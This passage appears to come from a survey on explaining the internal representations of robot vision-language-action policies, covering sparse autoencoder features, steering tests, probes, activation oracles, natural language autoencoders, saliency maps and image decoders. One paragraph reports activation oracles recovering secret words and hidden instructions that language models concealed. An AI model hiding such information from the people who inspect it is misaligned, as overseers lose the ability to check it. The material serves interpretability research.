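| π0.5 action expert | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, features chosen by event score were clearly more influential than those chosen by activity alone. In π0.5's backbone, no single feature made much difference. In its action expert, removing almost any heavily used feature was disastrous. This shows that the robot needs these features, but it doesn't support any particular label. For example, if removing a feature labelled "releasing the cup" makes the arm flail before it has picked up the cup, the result doesn't show that the feature represents releasing.

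Two further experiments make the labels look doubtful. In one, the researchers suppressed the best feature for each of 30 events, both in the task the event came from and in a different task. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the different one, and π0.5's fell by 24.0 and 26.9. These features may represent something general, such as grasping, but a label that mentions a particular task or object would be wrong.

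In the other, they partly suppressed an SAE feature and compared the result with pushes of the same size in other directions. Suppressing the SAE feature reduced π0.5's success rate from 99% to 77%. Pushing along a direction in which the internal values vary a lot reduced it to 79.5%, changing a single raw entry reduced it to 83%, and pushing along a random direction reduced it to 89%. None of these changes affected OpenVLA. Much of the damage in π0.5 therefore comes from disturbing the network at all.

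Measuring how a movement changes is more informative than counting failures. On two tasks in which π0.5 had to place a bowl, amplifying one feature by half made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 centimetres higher in one task, and amplifying another made it lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher in the other. The robot succeeded in every trial at that strength. It would be reasonable to tell people that these features influence how high the robot lifts things. However, the researchers had picked the first feature at random rather than finding it through their event scores. In a later test, a feature chosen by its event score added only 0.9 centimetres. It also did not increase the lift when the robot had an unrelated instruction, which suggests that it adjusts a movement already under way rather than starting one.

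Jin and colleagues also experimented with a real arm, asking it to approach either the red or the yellow chips on a table. Suppressing selected features near the end of the action expert left the hand further from the requested colour, and stronger suppression increased the distance. Effects at earlier layers were noisier. They could not reliably choose which colour the arm approached, and they limited the strength of the changes because large ones can make the arm move dangerously.

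### General and memorised features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, start from the features and ask which ones apply beyond the training data. A general feature responds to the same kind of event, such as grasping an object, in many different runs, while a memorised feature is tied to particular training demonstrations. For several grasp-related features, they examined the four runs in which each was most active. The runs for each memorised feature showed nearly identical scenes, while those for each general feature covered different scenes, tasks and kinds of grasp.

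An SAE has too many features to inspect individually, so Swann and colleagues describe each one by a few statistics. These include the share of runs in which it is active, how often it switches on within a run, how long it stays on, and how strongly it activates. General features tend to switch on briefly and repeatedly in many runs, whereas memorised ones often stay on for much of a run. The researchers labelled a random sample by hand and trained a simple classifier on the statistics to sort the rest. The large majority were memorised.

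Steering with general features changed the robot's behaviour in ways that matched their labels, across different tasks and scenes. Such a match supports a label better than a drop in success does, because the label predicts a particular change. Grant and colleagues report that the team also used features of π0.5 on a real arm to influence which object the arm chose when it had no instruction.

The training data strongly affected which features the SAEs found. Fine-tuning on a small dataset produced more memorised features. Training on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot recordings, produced more general ones, as did knowledge insulation, which keeps fine-tuning from damaging what the vision-language model had already learned.

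A memorised feature can still be worth showing to a person. If it is active only in clips from one training scene, and then becomes active at the person's own table, the robot may be repeating a sequence of movements from training that doesn't fit the new setting.

The classifier can also mistake a rare concept for a memorised scene. Suppose a phone appears in only 2 of 100 training runs and stays in view throughout both. A feature that represents phones perfectly would be active in 2% of runs and stay on for a long time, like a feature that memorised a scene. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the training recordings alone, so they would have to put a phone in new scenes and see whether the feature responds.

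*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) also separates "reactive" features, which describe the present, from "predictive" features, which anticipate the future, and keeps "memorised" as a third category. A person at the coffee table might want to know whether the robot registers that its hand is near the laptop only once it is there, or represents this in advance.

They compared three VLAs with four world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as which action to take. Some of these models predict the future before choosing an action, some predict both together, and others predict the future only during training. In LIBERO, most of the seven models succeeded in over 95% of runs, but they differed in how much they disturbed other objects. Cosmos Policy, which predicts the future and the action together, moved these objects along paths with an average length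 of 0.017 simulator units, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for the VLAs. FastWAM, which predicts the future only during training, averaged 0.67.

Predictive features were clearest in LingBot-VA, which predicts the future before it acts. In Cosmos Policy, information about the future was more entangled, and the models that predict only during training held it in a compressed form. These differences may not generalise to other designs, because LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy were each the only model of their type in the comparison, and LingBot-VA ran on only one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks.

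One of the measures behind the "predictive" label compares a feature's direction with the robot's internal values a few steps later. When a scene changes slowly, those values are almost the same as the current ones, so a feature that only describes the present can score well. Mai and colleagues partly compensate by also checking how well each feature predicts the robot's next actions. A more direct test of whether a feature is predictive would use pairs of scenes that look alike now but are about to turn out differently.

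### Does a feature represent an object or a place?

If a cup always stood in the same spot during training, a feature that seems to represent "cup" may instead represent that spot. Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature cannot show which one it represents, because the object and its location always appeared together in training.

They therefore recorded a whole set of the action expert's internal values while a robot did one task, then wrote them into the network while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. π0.5 followed the movements of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs. Random values of the same size did not have this effect. The rate was about 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5, two other VLAs. GR00T's rate dropped to 7% under a different measure of which task the arm was following.

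Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm and moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the transplanted values, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper there, even when there was nothing to grip. They conclude that the action expert holds a sequence of movements tied to fixed coordinates, and they think this explains why VLAs so often fail in benchmarks after someone moves an object slightly.

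The failures in the benchmarks are real, but the transplant alone doesn't show that fixed coordinates cause them. The transplant took place in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where any robot must represent the movement it is about to make. Transplanting those values would send the hand to the old position even if the robot normally tracked objects perfectly. Without the transplant, the real arm did go to the moved object.

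Their linear probes led them to the same part of the network, the late layers. In every VLA they tested, a probe there could tell with over 99% accuracy which kind of instruction the robot had received. But the robots often acted as if they had received no instruction. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 97% of 30 runs. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time when the scene made the target obvious, but only 12% when the scene allowed several goals. The robots seem to rely on the instruction mainly when the scene leaves the goal open.

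Grant and colleagues infer that the robot understands the instruction and the scene correctly, and that failures arise later, where it generates movements. Suning Huang and colleagues, who saw a fine-tuned π0.5 fail in the same way on a real robot, attributed the failure to changes in its visual encoder instead. The probe result does not rule this out, because a robot can detect which kind of instruction it received and still misjudge where the object is. Testing a probe for the object's position after someone has moved the object would be a better way to decide between the two explanations.

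The evidence about where π0.5 represents its goal is stronger. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and added one direction to an early layer of the backbone. The robot then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 for a random direction and 12 with no change. At a different layer, a direction built from 32 SAE features worked in 64 of 150 runs, compared with 74 for the full direction. An explanation of what the robot is trying to do could therefore draw on features in the backbone, even though removing them one at a time had seemed to make little difference.

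### From clips to a tested label

To explain a feature, a person watches clips in which it is active, along with a plot of its strength over time, and proposes a label. Swann and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its activity consistently coincides with an identifiable event or visual state, both within and across runs. A person can judge this from video without knowing anything about the network.

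The label is then a hypothesis. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a study of image-recognition models, requires explanations to be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough to guide changes to the model. A label can fail the last two even if everyone who watches the clips agrees on it.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 clips from the coffee table, and the robot's hand is near a laptop in 100 of them. A feature is active in 40 clips, 38 of which show a nearby laptop. The engineer shows people the 20 clips where the feature is most active. All 20 contain a laptop, so they agree on the label "laptop nearby". The label is right in 95% of the clips where the feature is active, but the feature is inactive in 62 of the 100 laptop clips, perhaps because it responds only to open laptops. People who hear that the robot "recognises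 laptops" may then leave a closed one in its path.

The engineer has to start from the concept to find the gap, because showing more of the strongest clips would not reveal it. This means collecting scenes with open and closed laptops, in different colours and positions, and checking whether the feature is active in each. Scenes with similar objects, such as a dark tray, show whether the label is too narrow. If the feature is inactive for closed laptops, the robot may still represent them through another feature, because SAEs sometimes split one concept into several. The engineer then needs to make the label more specific and look for another feature that represents closed laptops.

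The engineer can then suppress the feature during a delivery. If the label is right and the robot uses the feature to avoid laptops, the arm should stop going around an open laptop while still keeping the cup upright. Suppressing a random feature of similar strength should not change the detour. For the reverse test, making the arm avoid a laptop that isn't there, the engineer has to add the feature's direction to the internal values, because multiplying the feature's strength has no effect when it is zero.

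Some features have no good label. Grant and colleagues found features that at first seemed to represent a concept but actually encoded general movements without a clear meaning. Features that are easy to name may also matter least. When Grant and colleagues removed the features of π0.5 that best matched object concepts, its success rate stayed at 93%, whereas removing a feature that tracked its movements lowered the rate by 14 points. Across the five VLAs, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept and task combinations tested, probably because several features represent the same concept. One label may therefore describe only part of what the robot uses.

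The list of features also depends on chance. Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same robot data with different random starting values. At most two of the five top-ranked features matched between any two SAEs. In π0.5's action expert, removing the top features still did great damage with any of the three, so each SAE had found something important. But two engineers could give a household different accounts of the same robot, and both might fit their clips. Training a second SAE and checking whether it has a feature that fits the same label would at least show which labels depend on a single training run.

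## Putting the representation into words

A tested feature label is only a word or two beside a number. A person at the coffee table would probably prefer a sentence, such as "The arm is going around the laptop because it is 20 centimetres away." Software can produce this sentence by filling in a template, by reading words out of the robot's own network, or by asking a language model to explain a video or log of the run. All three methods could produce the same sentence, but how much it reveals about the robot depends on which method was used.

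### What the words are computed from

Suppose two robots make the same detour. One tracks the distance to the laptop. The other tracks only the distance to the table's edge, which happens to keep it clear of the laptop in this scene. A language model that receives the video and the instruction will probably write that the robot avoided the laptop to protect it from spills. It will write this about both robots, because its input is the same for both:

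text = g(o, a)

Here o is the scene, a is what the robot did, and g is the language model. The robot's representation φ_R doesn't appear in the formula. A better language model may produce more accurate guesses, but its output can't reveal a difference in φ_R that left the robot's actions unchanged.

A template that reports the translated laptop distance instead computes its text from f̂(φ_R(o_R)). Words that an engineer reads from the network's weights or activations (its internal values in a given scene) also come from the robot. Swapping the robot's network for another could change these texts even if the scene and the movements stayed the same. They can still be wrong, because f̂ may be a poor fit or the words may describe something that doesn't influence the arm. But an explanation written from the video alone contains nothing about the robot that an attentive viewer couldn't have inferred.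 The same is true of the phrases in Jin and colleagues' study, which a vision-language model wrote from clips of each event.

### Templates

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents algorithms that let a robot describe its policy and answer co-workers' questions about it. Hayes and Shah started from the premise that people may not learn much about a robot's behaviour even if they can inspect its code. They applied the algorithms to controllers written as explicit conditions and to controllers that had learned by trial and error, with and without neural networks.

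A simple version for the coffee table could answer the question "When do you take the detour?" It needs a list of named conditions that software can check. The software runs the policy in scenes with different combinations of these conditions and records what the robot does:

| Laptop within 30 cm | Phone on the table | Robot's path |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Detour |
| Yes | No | Detour |
| No | Yes | Straight |
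| No | No | Straight |

The phone makes no difference, so the software leaves it out and fills in the template to read "I take the detour when the laptop is within 30 centimetres." A robot that tracked only the table's edge would have produced different results, because moving the laptop would not have changed its path. People can therefore use the completed sentence to tell the two robots apart without looking inside the network, provided that the software can test the policy in scenes other than the one the person saw.

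The number of combinations doubles with every condition, so twenty conditions give more than a million. The list can also leave out a condition that matters, such as a blue towel in the background. Scenes in the same row of the table will then sometimes lead to different paths, which shows that something is missing. This check fails if the towel appears in exactly the scenes with a nearby laptop.

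### Words in the network's weights

Templates can only use names that somebody supplied. But a VLA starts out as a vision-language model that can output words, and an engineer can use that vocabulary to look for names inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) does this with OpenVLA and π0.

They looked at the feedforward part of each layer, which adds a vector to the robot's internal values:

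FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) · w_i

The input x determines each activation f_i(x), which is a single number. The value vectors w_i are fixed once training ends. Each value vector has the same length as the final vector that the model converts into token probabilities, so an engineer can apply the same conversion to a value vector and see which tokens it would make most likely.

Suppose the internal values have two entries, and the model scores each word by multiplying each entry by a weight for that word and adding the results. The weights are (1, 0) for "slow", (0.8, 0.2) for "careful", (0, 1) for "cup" and (−1, 0) for "fast". A value vector of (0.9, 0.3) then scores 0.9 for "slow", 0.78 for "careful", 0.3 for "cup" and −0.9 for "fast". Its top words are "slow" and "careful", so an engineer might label the vector "slow". The list would be the same for an empty table, because it depends only on the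 weights. To explain a particular run, the engineer also has to check how strongly the vector was active during that run.

Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0 was built from. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. Some patterns were in meaning, such as a π0 vector for strength ("tough", "strongest"), and others only in spelling. Meaningful vectors were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, although robot training had optimised π0 only to output actions.

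The rule is lenient. A vocabulary usually contains several versions of each word, with and without capitals or a leading space, so a single word can supply all four tokens. One vector that the researchers later used for "slow" had four versions of that word among its top ten tokens, mixed with fragments such as "maksi" and "lacable". Whoever applies the rule also chooses the pattern after seeing the list, so it would help to know how often lists from random vectors pass. A list can also indicate a topic without a direction. For example, one vector in the "low" group had "low" and "high" as its top two tokens.

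### Testing the words by steering

To test whether the words were related to movement, Häon and colleagues picked groups of value vectors with related top words and set their activations to a fixed number while the robot worked. In simulation, they compared "fast" and "slow" groups in OpenVLA on ten long tasks, running each task ten times and varying the groups' size and strength. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, and up to 148.54% further in some settings.

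The effect varied widely across the ten comparisons, from d = −0.091 to d = 1.419, where d is the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the data. The negative value suggests that in at least one setting "fast" produced slightly smaller movements than "slow". Häon and colleagues report that all ten differences were statistically significant, but an effect as small as 0.091 normally wouldn't be significant with a hundred pairs of runs. The test may have counted individual time steps, which are not independent, so the significance levels deserve less weight than the effect sizes.

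Among vectors whose top word was "up", activating those from the second half of the network moved the hand by an average of 0.086 in the measured direction, while activating those from the first half moved it by only 0.007. Vectors with the same top word can therefore affect the arm very differently.

For the tests on a real UR5 arm, the researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height, all with the same instruction. They then activated six vectors for "low" or six for "high". The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, which is good evidence for their label because nothing in the fine-tuning instructions connected the word to height. Adding "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect, and six random vectors made little difference. But the "high" vectors left the arm moving much as it did without steering, so the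 test did not support their label. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated its normal path as high.

The results for speed followed the same pattern, with an effect for "slow" but hardly any for "fast". Here the researchers calculated what the robot would do under each condition but always executed the unsteered action, so steering never slowed the arm. The labels were also imprecise, since three of the six "slow" vectors were about "safe" and two of the six "fast" vectors were about "risk".

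In both tests, the random comparison used a single set of six vectors, so it gives little indication of how much random sets vary. The instruction "low place penguin in basket" is an odd way to ask for a low path, and a more natural request might have worked better. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a group of vectors can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

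### Movements have no dictionary

A more basic objection to reading a robot through its vocabulary is that its output is movement, and the movements have no names. Häon and colleagues found action tokens among the top tokens in every layer, most often in the last one. The top ten tokens of one vector in π0's first layer were all numbered action codes. In OpenVLA's "up" group, one list contains an action token with the value 0.428, but it is unclear from the number alone whether it refers to a shift or a rotation. A separate action expert with continuous outputs, like the one in π0.5, has no output tokens, so this method can't assign words to it. Yet in Jin and colleagues' experiments, removing single features did the most damage in the action expert.

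An engineer could name an action token by executing it and describing the result, for example "two centimetres up". But verbs like "push" and "sweep" describe whole trajectories. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about such verbs survives when software converts a trajectory into tokens. The study used 27,271 recordings of a real robot arm controlled by people, each with an instruction containing one of 17 verbs.

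Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the verb and measured the results in bits, where one bit distinguishes between two equally likely verbs. Adding the movement to the first and last camera images provided 0.059 more bits of information about the verb, while adding the images to the movement provided 0.282 more. Verbs thus depend mostly on the outcome, but partly on how the arm moved. For "fold", the outcome provided nearly all the information, and "move" and "put" accounted for about two-thirds of the information the movement added.

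The original trajectories contained about 1.26 bits of information about the verb. All three common ways of turning them into tokens lost some of this, and stronger compression generally lost more. Some loss is unsurprising, since tokens can't contain more information about the verb than the trajectories they came from. The loss limits explanations because if a push and a lift produce the same tokens, any text computed from the tokens alone must describe both identically. The robot's camera images or earlier layers may still contain the difference. The figures are estimates, since any information a classifier failed to find counts as lost.

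Li and colleagues then built SALT, a tokeniser designed to keep the distinctions language makes. Its tokens must both reconstruct the trajectory and let a vision-language model with fixed weights generate the recording's instruction. SALT recovered the lost verb information at every level of compression they tested, and some of its codes became specific to actions such as "flip". Robots trained with it succeeded in 71.9% of runs in SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, compared with 42.7% for the same kind of tokeniser without language and 31.2% for FAST, which π0-FAST uses.

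A code that appears almost only when the arm flips something would be much easier to explain to a person than a generic one. The higher success rate shows that these codes help the robot work, but it would take a separate test to find out whether they help people understand the robot better.

### Asking a second model about the activations

Word lists are crude, and an engineer would rather ask the network a question: "Is the hand close to the laptop?" LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed in 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it to a much wider range of questions. It works as follows:

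1. Run the model under study on a text and record its internal vectors.
2. Give a second copy of the model a question, with placeholder tokens in front of it, and add the recorded vectors to the copy's internal values at those positions.
3. Train the copy to give the correct answer, which the researchers know from the original text.

The training set contained about a million examples. Some questions were about instructions the first model had received, some asked for a yes-or-no classification of the text, and some asked which words came before or after the recorded position.

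Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with hidden information. In one test, the oracle named a secret word that models hinted at but never stated 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that examines the model's internals. In another, it identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. When asked for facts about invented people that a model had learned in training, the oracle was right about 14% of the time for the openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These tests are difficult because the answers don't appear in the text that the first model was reading. Still, in some of them most of the oracle's answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

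These models were all language models, and there seems to be no published case of anyone training such an oracle on a robot policy's activations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) comes closest. Its system fits SAEs to several VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0.5, names the features by a fixed rule, and has a language model write a note about the failure. That language model has no special training in reading activations, so its note can only be as faithful as the feature names.

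An oracle for a robot looks feasible, at least for the part of a VLA that began as a vision-language model. A simulator could supply the correct answers for training. But a language model is far more flexible than a linear probe, so its answers would need to be checked with control tasks and interventions, like those of any other flexible map. Inserting the vectors as Karvonen and colleagues do would also lose information, because they rescale each vector to a standard length. For example, (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2) would become the same input. If a robot encoded a distance in the length of the vector, the oracle couldn't recover it.

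Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions with known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an NLA as two language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for a small reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the texts readable and informative for three of Anthropic's Claude models, but the texts also contained false claims about what the model had read, and further training didn't make these less frequent.

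In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction is the wrong test, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. At the coffee table, the first model might write "near the red laptop" whenever the hand is near the table's edge. The second model could learn what this phrase stands for and rebuild the activation perfectly, but the phrase would still mislead people who read it.

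There is some evidence that this happens. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an early test by Chalnev in which the texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed individual claims in such texts and found that a text can pass the reconstruction test on its gist even if some of its claims are not faithful. The fix that worked in its experiments was to train the model under study so that linear maps can read chosen quantities from it. People who teach a robot one feature at a time do something similar.

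The robot's own network can also write the text. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) trains one model to output a short description of its next step together with the action tokens. This ties the text to the robot more closely than a separate model would. But the model learns the descriptions by imitating captions, so it could produce the description from one part of its internal values and the action from another. If it generates the description before the action, an engineer could change "go around the laptop" to "go straight" and see whether the arm goes straight.

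### When the instruction explains nothing

The easiest explanation to write is that the robot did something because a person asked it to. A language model with access to the instruction will tend to produce it, and it sounds obviously true. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, show why it may not be. They trained a VLA without any instructions and compared it with one that received them. RoboCasa is a simulated benchmark of kitchen tasks, and the other rows are the four parts of LIBERO:

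| Test | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In most of these tests, each scene is paired with one task, so the scene alone identifies the task. In LIBERO Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer are used for several tasks, and the robot without instructions nearly always failed.

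Lian and colleagues put this as a limit on information:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the action a reveals about the instruction ℓ once we know the scene v. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If the coffee table always appears with the instruction "bring the coffee", the right side is zero, and no recording of the robot at that table can show whether it used the instruction. With four equally likely instructions, the limit is two bits, enough to identify one of the four.

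The robot without instructions was a separately trained model, so the comparison shows that instructions were hardly necessary for most of these tasks. It doesn't show that the robot which received instructions ignored them. To test that, an engineer has to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same. Examining the network's internal values is not enough. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), linear probes identified the requested object almost perfectly from the internal values of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but the robots did not reliably choose that object. "The robot is looking for the red cup" could therefore accurately describe what the network encodes but poorly predict where the arm will go.

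### Explanations written from logs

Many recent systems give a language model information about a robot and have it write the explanation. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) mentions sources ranging from logs of past runs to behaviour trees, which are diagrams of the conditions and actions that make up a controller. The choice of source matters more than the choice of language model. A log of positions and times describes only what happened, whereas a behaviour tree is part of what drives the robot, so an accurate paraphrase of it describes the robot's actual rules.

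Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tried to keep the language model from inventing things by using an ontology, a formal list of concepts and relations from which software can draw logical conclusions. In 18 runs, a robot and one person inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. For each run, the software recorded the number of inspections, the total time and how often the robot was unsure about a case. The software called a value typical if it fell in the narrowest range covering at least 68% of the runs, here 13 of 18, and called a run typical if all three of its values were typical.

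An existing program then compared the runs in pairs, 153 in total, and listed the differences in logically correct but clumsy sentences. A language model, gpt-oss:20b, rewrote each list with instructions to make it shorter and simpler while keeping the meaning. The researchers scored the results at three levels of detail:

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Similarity to original |
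|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 18.7 | 87 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 741.7 | 104.7 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,788.6 | 131.8 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

The texts clearly became shorter, and at the two higher levels of detail they became easier to read according to a formula based on word and sentence length. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also conclude that the texts kept their meaning, but their similarity score can't establish this because it only compares how often each word occurs, leaving out very common ones. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would get a perfect score of 1 despite having opposite meanings. Since the original is a list of separate facts, a program could instead check every number and comparison in the new text against it. None of these measures involves a reader, so they can't show whether anyone understood the robot better.

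The explanations depend on one internal value of the robot, its image classifier's confidence. The robot counts as unsure when that confidence falls below a threshold. But a sentence reporting three doubtful cases doesn't show what caused the doubt. One classifier might struggle with scratches and another with reflections, and both would get the same sentence.

Fluent wording makes it easy to overlook how many claims a sentence contains. "The arm is going around the laptop because it is 20 centimetres away" implies that the robot represents the laptop rather than the table's edge, that it estimates the distance as 20 centimetres, and that this distance is causing the detour. Each claim must be tested separately, and testing the causal claim requires an intervention. If an engineer has checked only the distance, the sentence should be "The robot's estimate of the distance to the laptop is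 20 centimetres", even though a language model could easily write a more satisfying explanation.

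## Showing the representation in pictures and displays

People at the coffee table may find a picture easier to check than a sentence, because they can compare it with the table in front of them. Suppose the robot is carrying the cup 20 centimetres from the laptop, which is near the left edge of the table, with a blue towel in the background. An engineer could colour the camera image to show which parts affect the arm's movement, rebuild an image from the robot's internal values, plot many scenes as dots on a map, or draw the robot's plans onto the table itself. Any of these pictures could look convincing even if the robot tracks only the table's edge rather than the laptop.

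### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks the parts with the most influence on a network's output. The engineer picks one camera image and one output, such as the arm's sideways movement. The simplest method then computes the gradient

∂S/∂x

where S is the output and x is the list of pixel values. The gradient gives one number per pixel, which is how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Other methods blur or cover one region at a time and record how much the output changes.

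The choice of method can change which object stands out. Suppose the sideways movement equals 0.5 times the brightness of the laptop plus 2 times the brightness of the table's edge, and the towel has no effect. The gradient is 0.5 for the laptop and 2 for the edge, so the edge stands out. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, which here is the brightness. If the laptop's screen is bright (0.9) and the edge is dark (0.1), this gives 0.45 for the laptop and 0.2 for the edge, so the laptop stands out. Both calculations are correct, but someone who sees only the second map will probably conclude that the robot is responding mainly to the laptop.

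Even a good map doesn't show the distance. If the laptop is highlighted, its pixels influence the arm's movement, but the robot might be avoiding the laptop, using it as a landmark, or treating it as a sign of which task to do. The engineer could learn more about the distance by mapping which pixels affect the output of the translation function f̂, here the label "20 cm", instead of the arm's movement. If that map highlighted the table's edge but not the laptop, the person would have good reason to doubt the label.

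Attention maps show weights that a VLA already computes. At each layer, the network updates a token by taking a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens, and the engineer draws the image tokens' weights over the picture. But a large weight on a small vector contributes little. If the laptop has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of size 0.1, it adds 0.06, while an edge with a weight of 0.4 and a vector of size 2 adds 0.8. The map would highlight the laptop even though the edge contributed more.

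### Testing whether a map reflects the robot

A heat map that neatly outlines the laptop may not show what the robot has learned, because an edge detector would produce a similar outline without any information about the robot. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied them to image classifiers.

In the first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This gradually erases everything the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network learned nothing general about what the images show, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

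The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for or against the answer, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

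Passing the weight test is only a minimum requirement, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A map can depend on the network's weights and still give a poor account of why the network produced its output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image-classification transformer called HiT and found that randomising all its blocks changed the maps greatly. VLAs also use transformers, but HiT is a classifier built to be interpretable, so this result is weak evidence about the maps an engineer would get from a robot. The engineer can run the same test on the robot's own network. If the map still outlines the laptop after the weights are randomised, the outline came from the image.

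Another test is to change the scene. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain programs that had learned by trial and error, mostly to play video games. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of what the program had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested a famous claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Programs often dig a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps light up around it, which suggests that the program has learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side. If the explanation were right, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it didn't, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The original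 map therefore did not support the claim that the program had learned to aim at tunnels in general. The program may have learned to aim only at tunnels in familiar places, or the map may have been a poor guide to what it had learned.

They recommend writing the explanation as a claim that an experiment could disprove. For the coffee task, the claim might be "The laptop is highlighted because the robot has learned to estimate its distance from the laptop, and this makes the arm keep clear." The engineer then moves the laptop to the right and checks whether the highlight and the detour follow it. Moving the real laptop is better than blurring it in the image, because a blurred patch may be unlike anything the network has processed. But the engineer has to avoid changing anything else that matters, for example by uncovering a phone that the laptop had hidden.

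### Images decoded from internal values

A decoder works in the opposite direction. The engineer records the robot's internal values z together with the camera images, then trains a separate network D to rebuild each image from z. If the rebuilt image shows the laptop 20 centimetres from the hand, the robot's representation does not necessarily contain that distance.

The decoder may have added the laptop to the picture even if the representation z contains no information about it. Suppose z contains only the position of the hand. In 90% of the training images, a laptop stood at the left end of the table, and in the rest there was no laptop. If training minimises the squared error between pixels, the best D(z) is the average of all images that share the same z, and that average shows a slightly faint laptop on the left. A generative decoder, which produces one realistic image instead of an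 average, would draw a sharp laptop there nine times out of ten.

On a typical table, the picture would match the scene, and the person would believe that the robot represents the laptop. They would notice the mistake only if someone moved the laptop to the right and the laptop in the picture stayed on the left.

*Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2021) gives a clear example of such invented detail, although the invention was deliberate and the paper did not study a robot's representation. Its system, PICO, turns a photo into a list of features and transmits only some of them. It fills in the others with random values that are plausible given the transmitted ones, and a generative decoder turns the complete list into an image. When PICO transmitted the features needed to show whether someone wore glasses, it produced realistic faces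 with the right glasses but made-up hair and facial features.

PICO also suggests a way to tell real detail from invented detail. Reddy and colleagues generated several images from the same photo. The glasses appeared in all of them, while the angle of the head varied. An engineer could do the same with a robot by decoding one z many times. If the laptop moves from picture to picture, z doesn't determine where it is. If the laptop stays in place, that is weaker evidence that z does determine its position, because the decoder may always put laptops there.

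A decoder can also leave out something the robot represents. A phone covers so few pixels that a decoder can omit it while barely increasing the error. In one of PICO's examples, the generative model distorted a yellow sports car even when the system transmitted every feature, because the model's features did not describe that car well. An engineer who sees no phone in the decoded image should therefore try a linear probe for the phone before concluding that the robot does not represent it.

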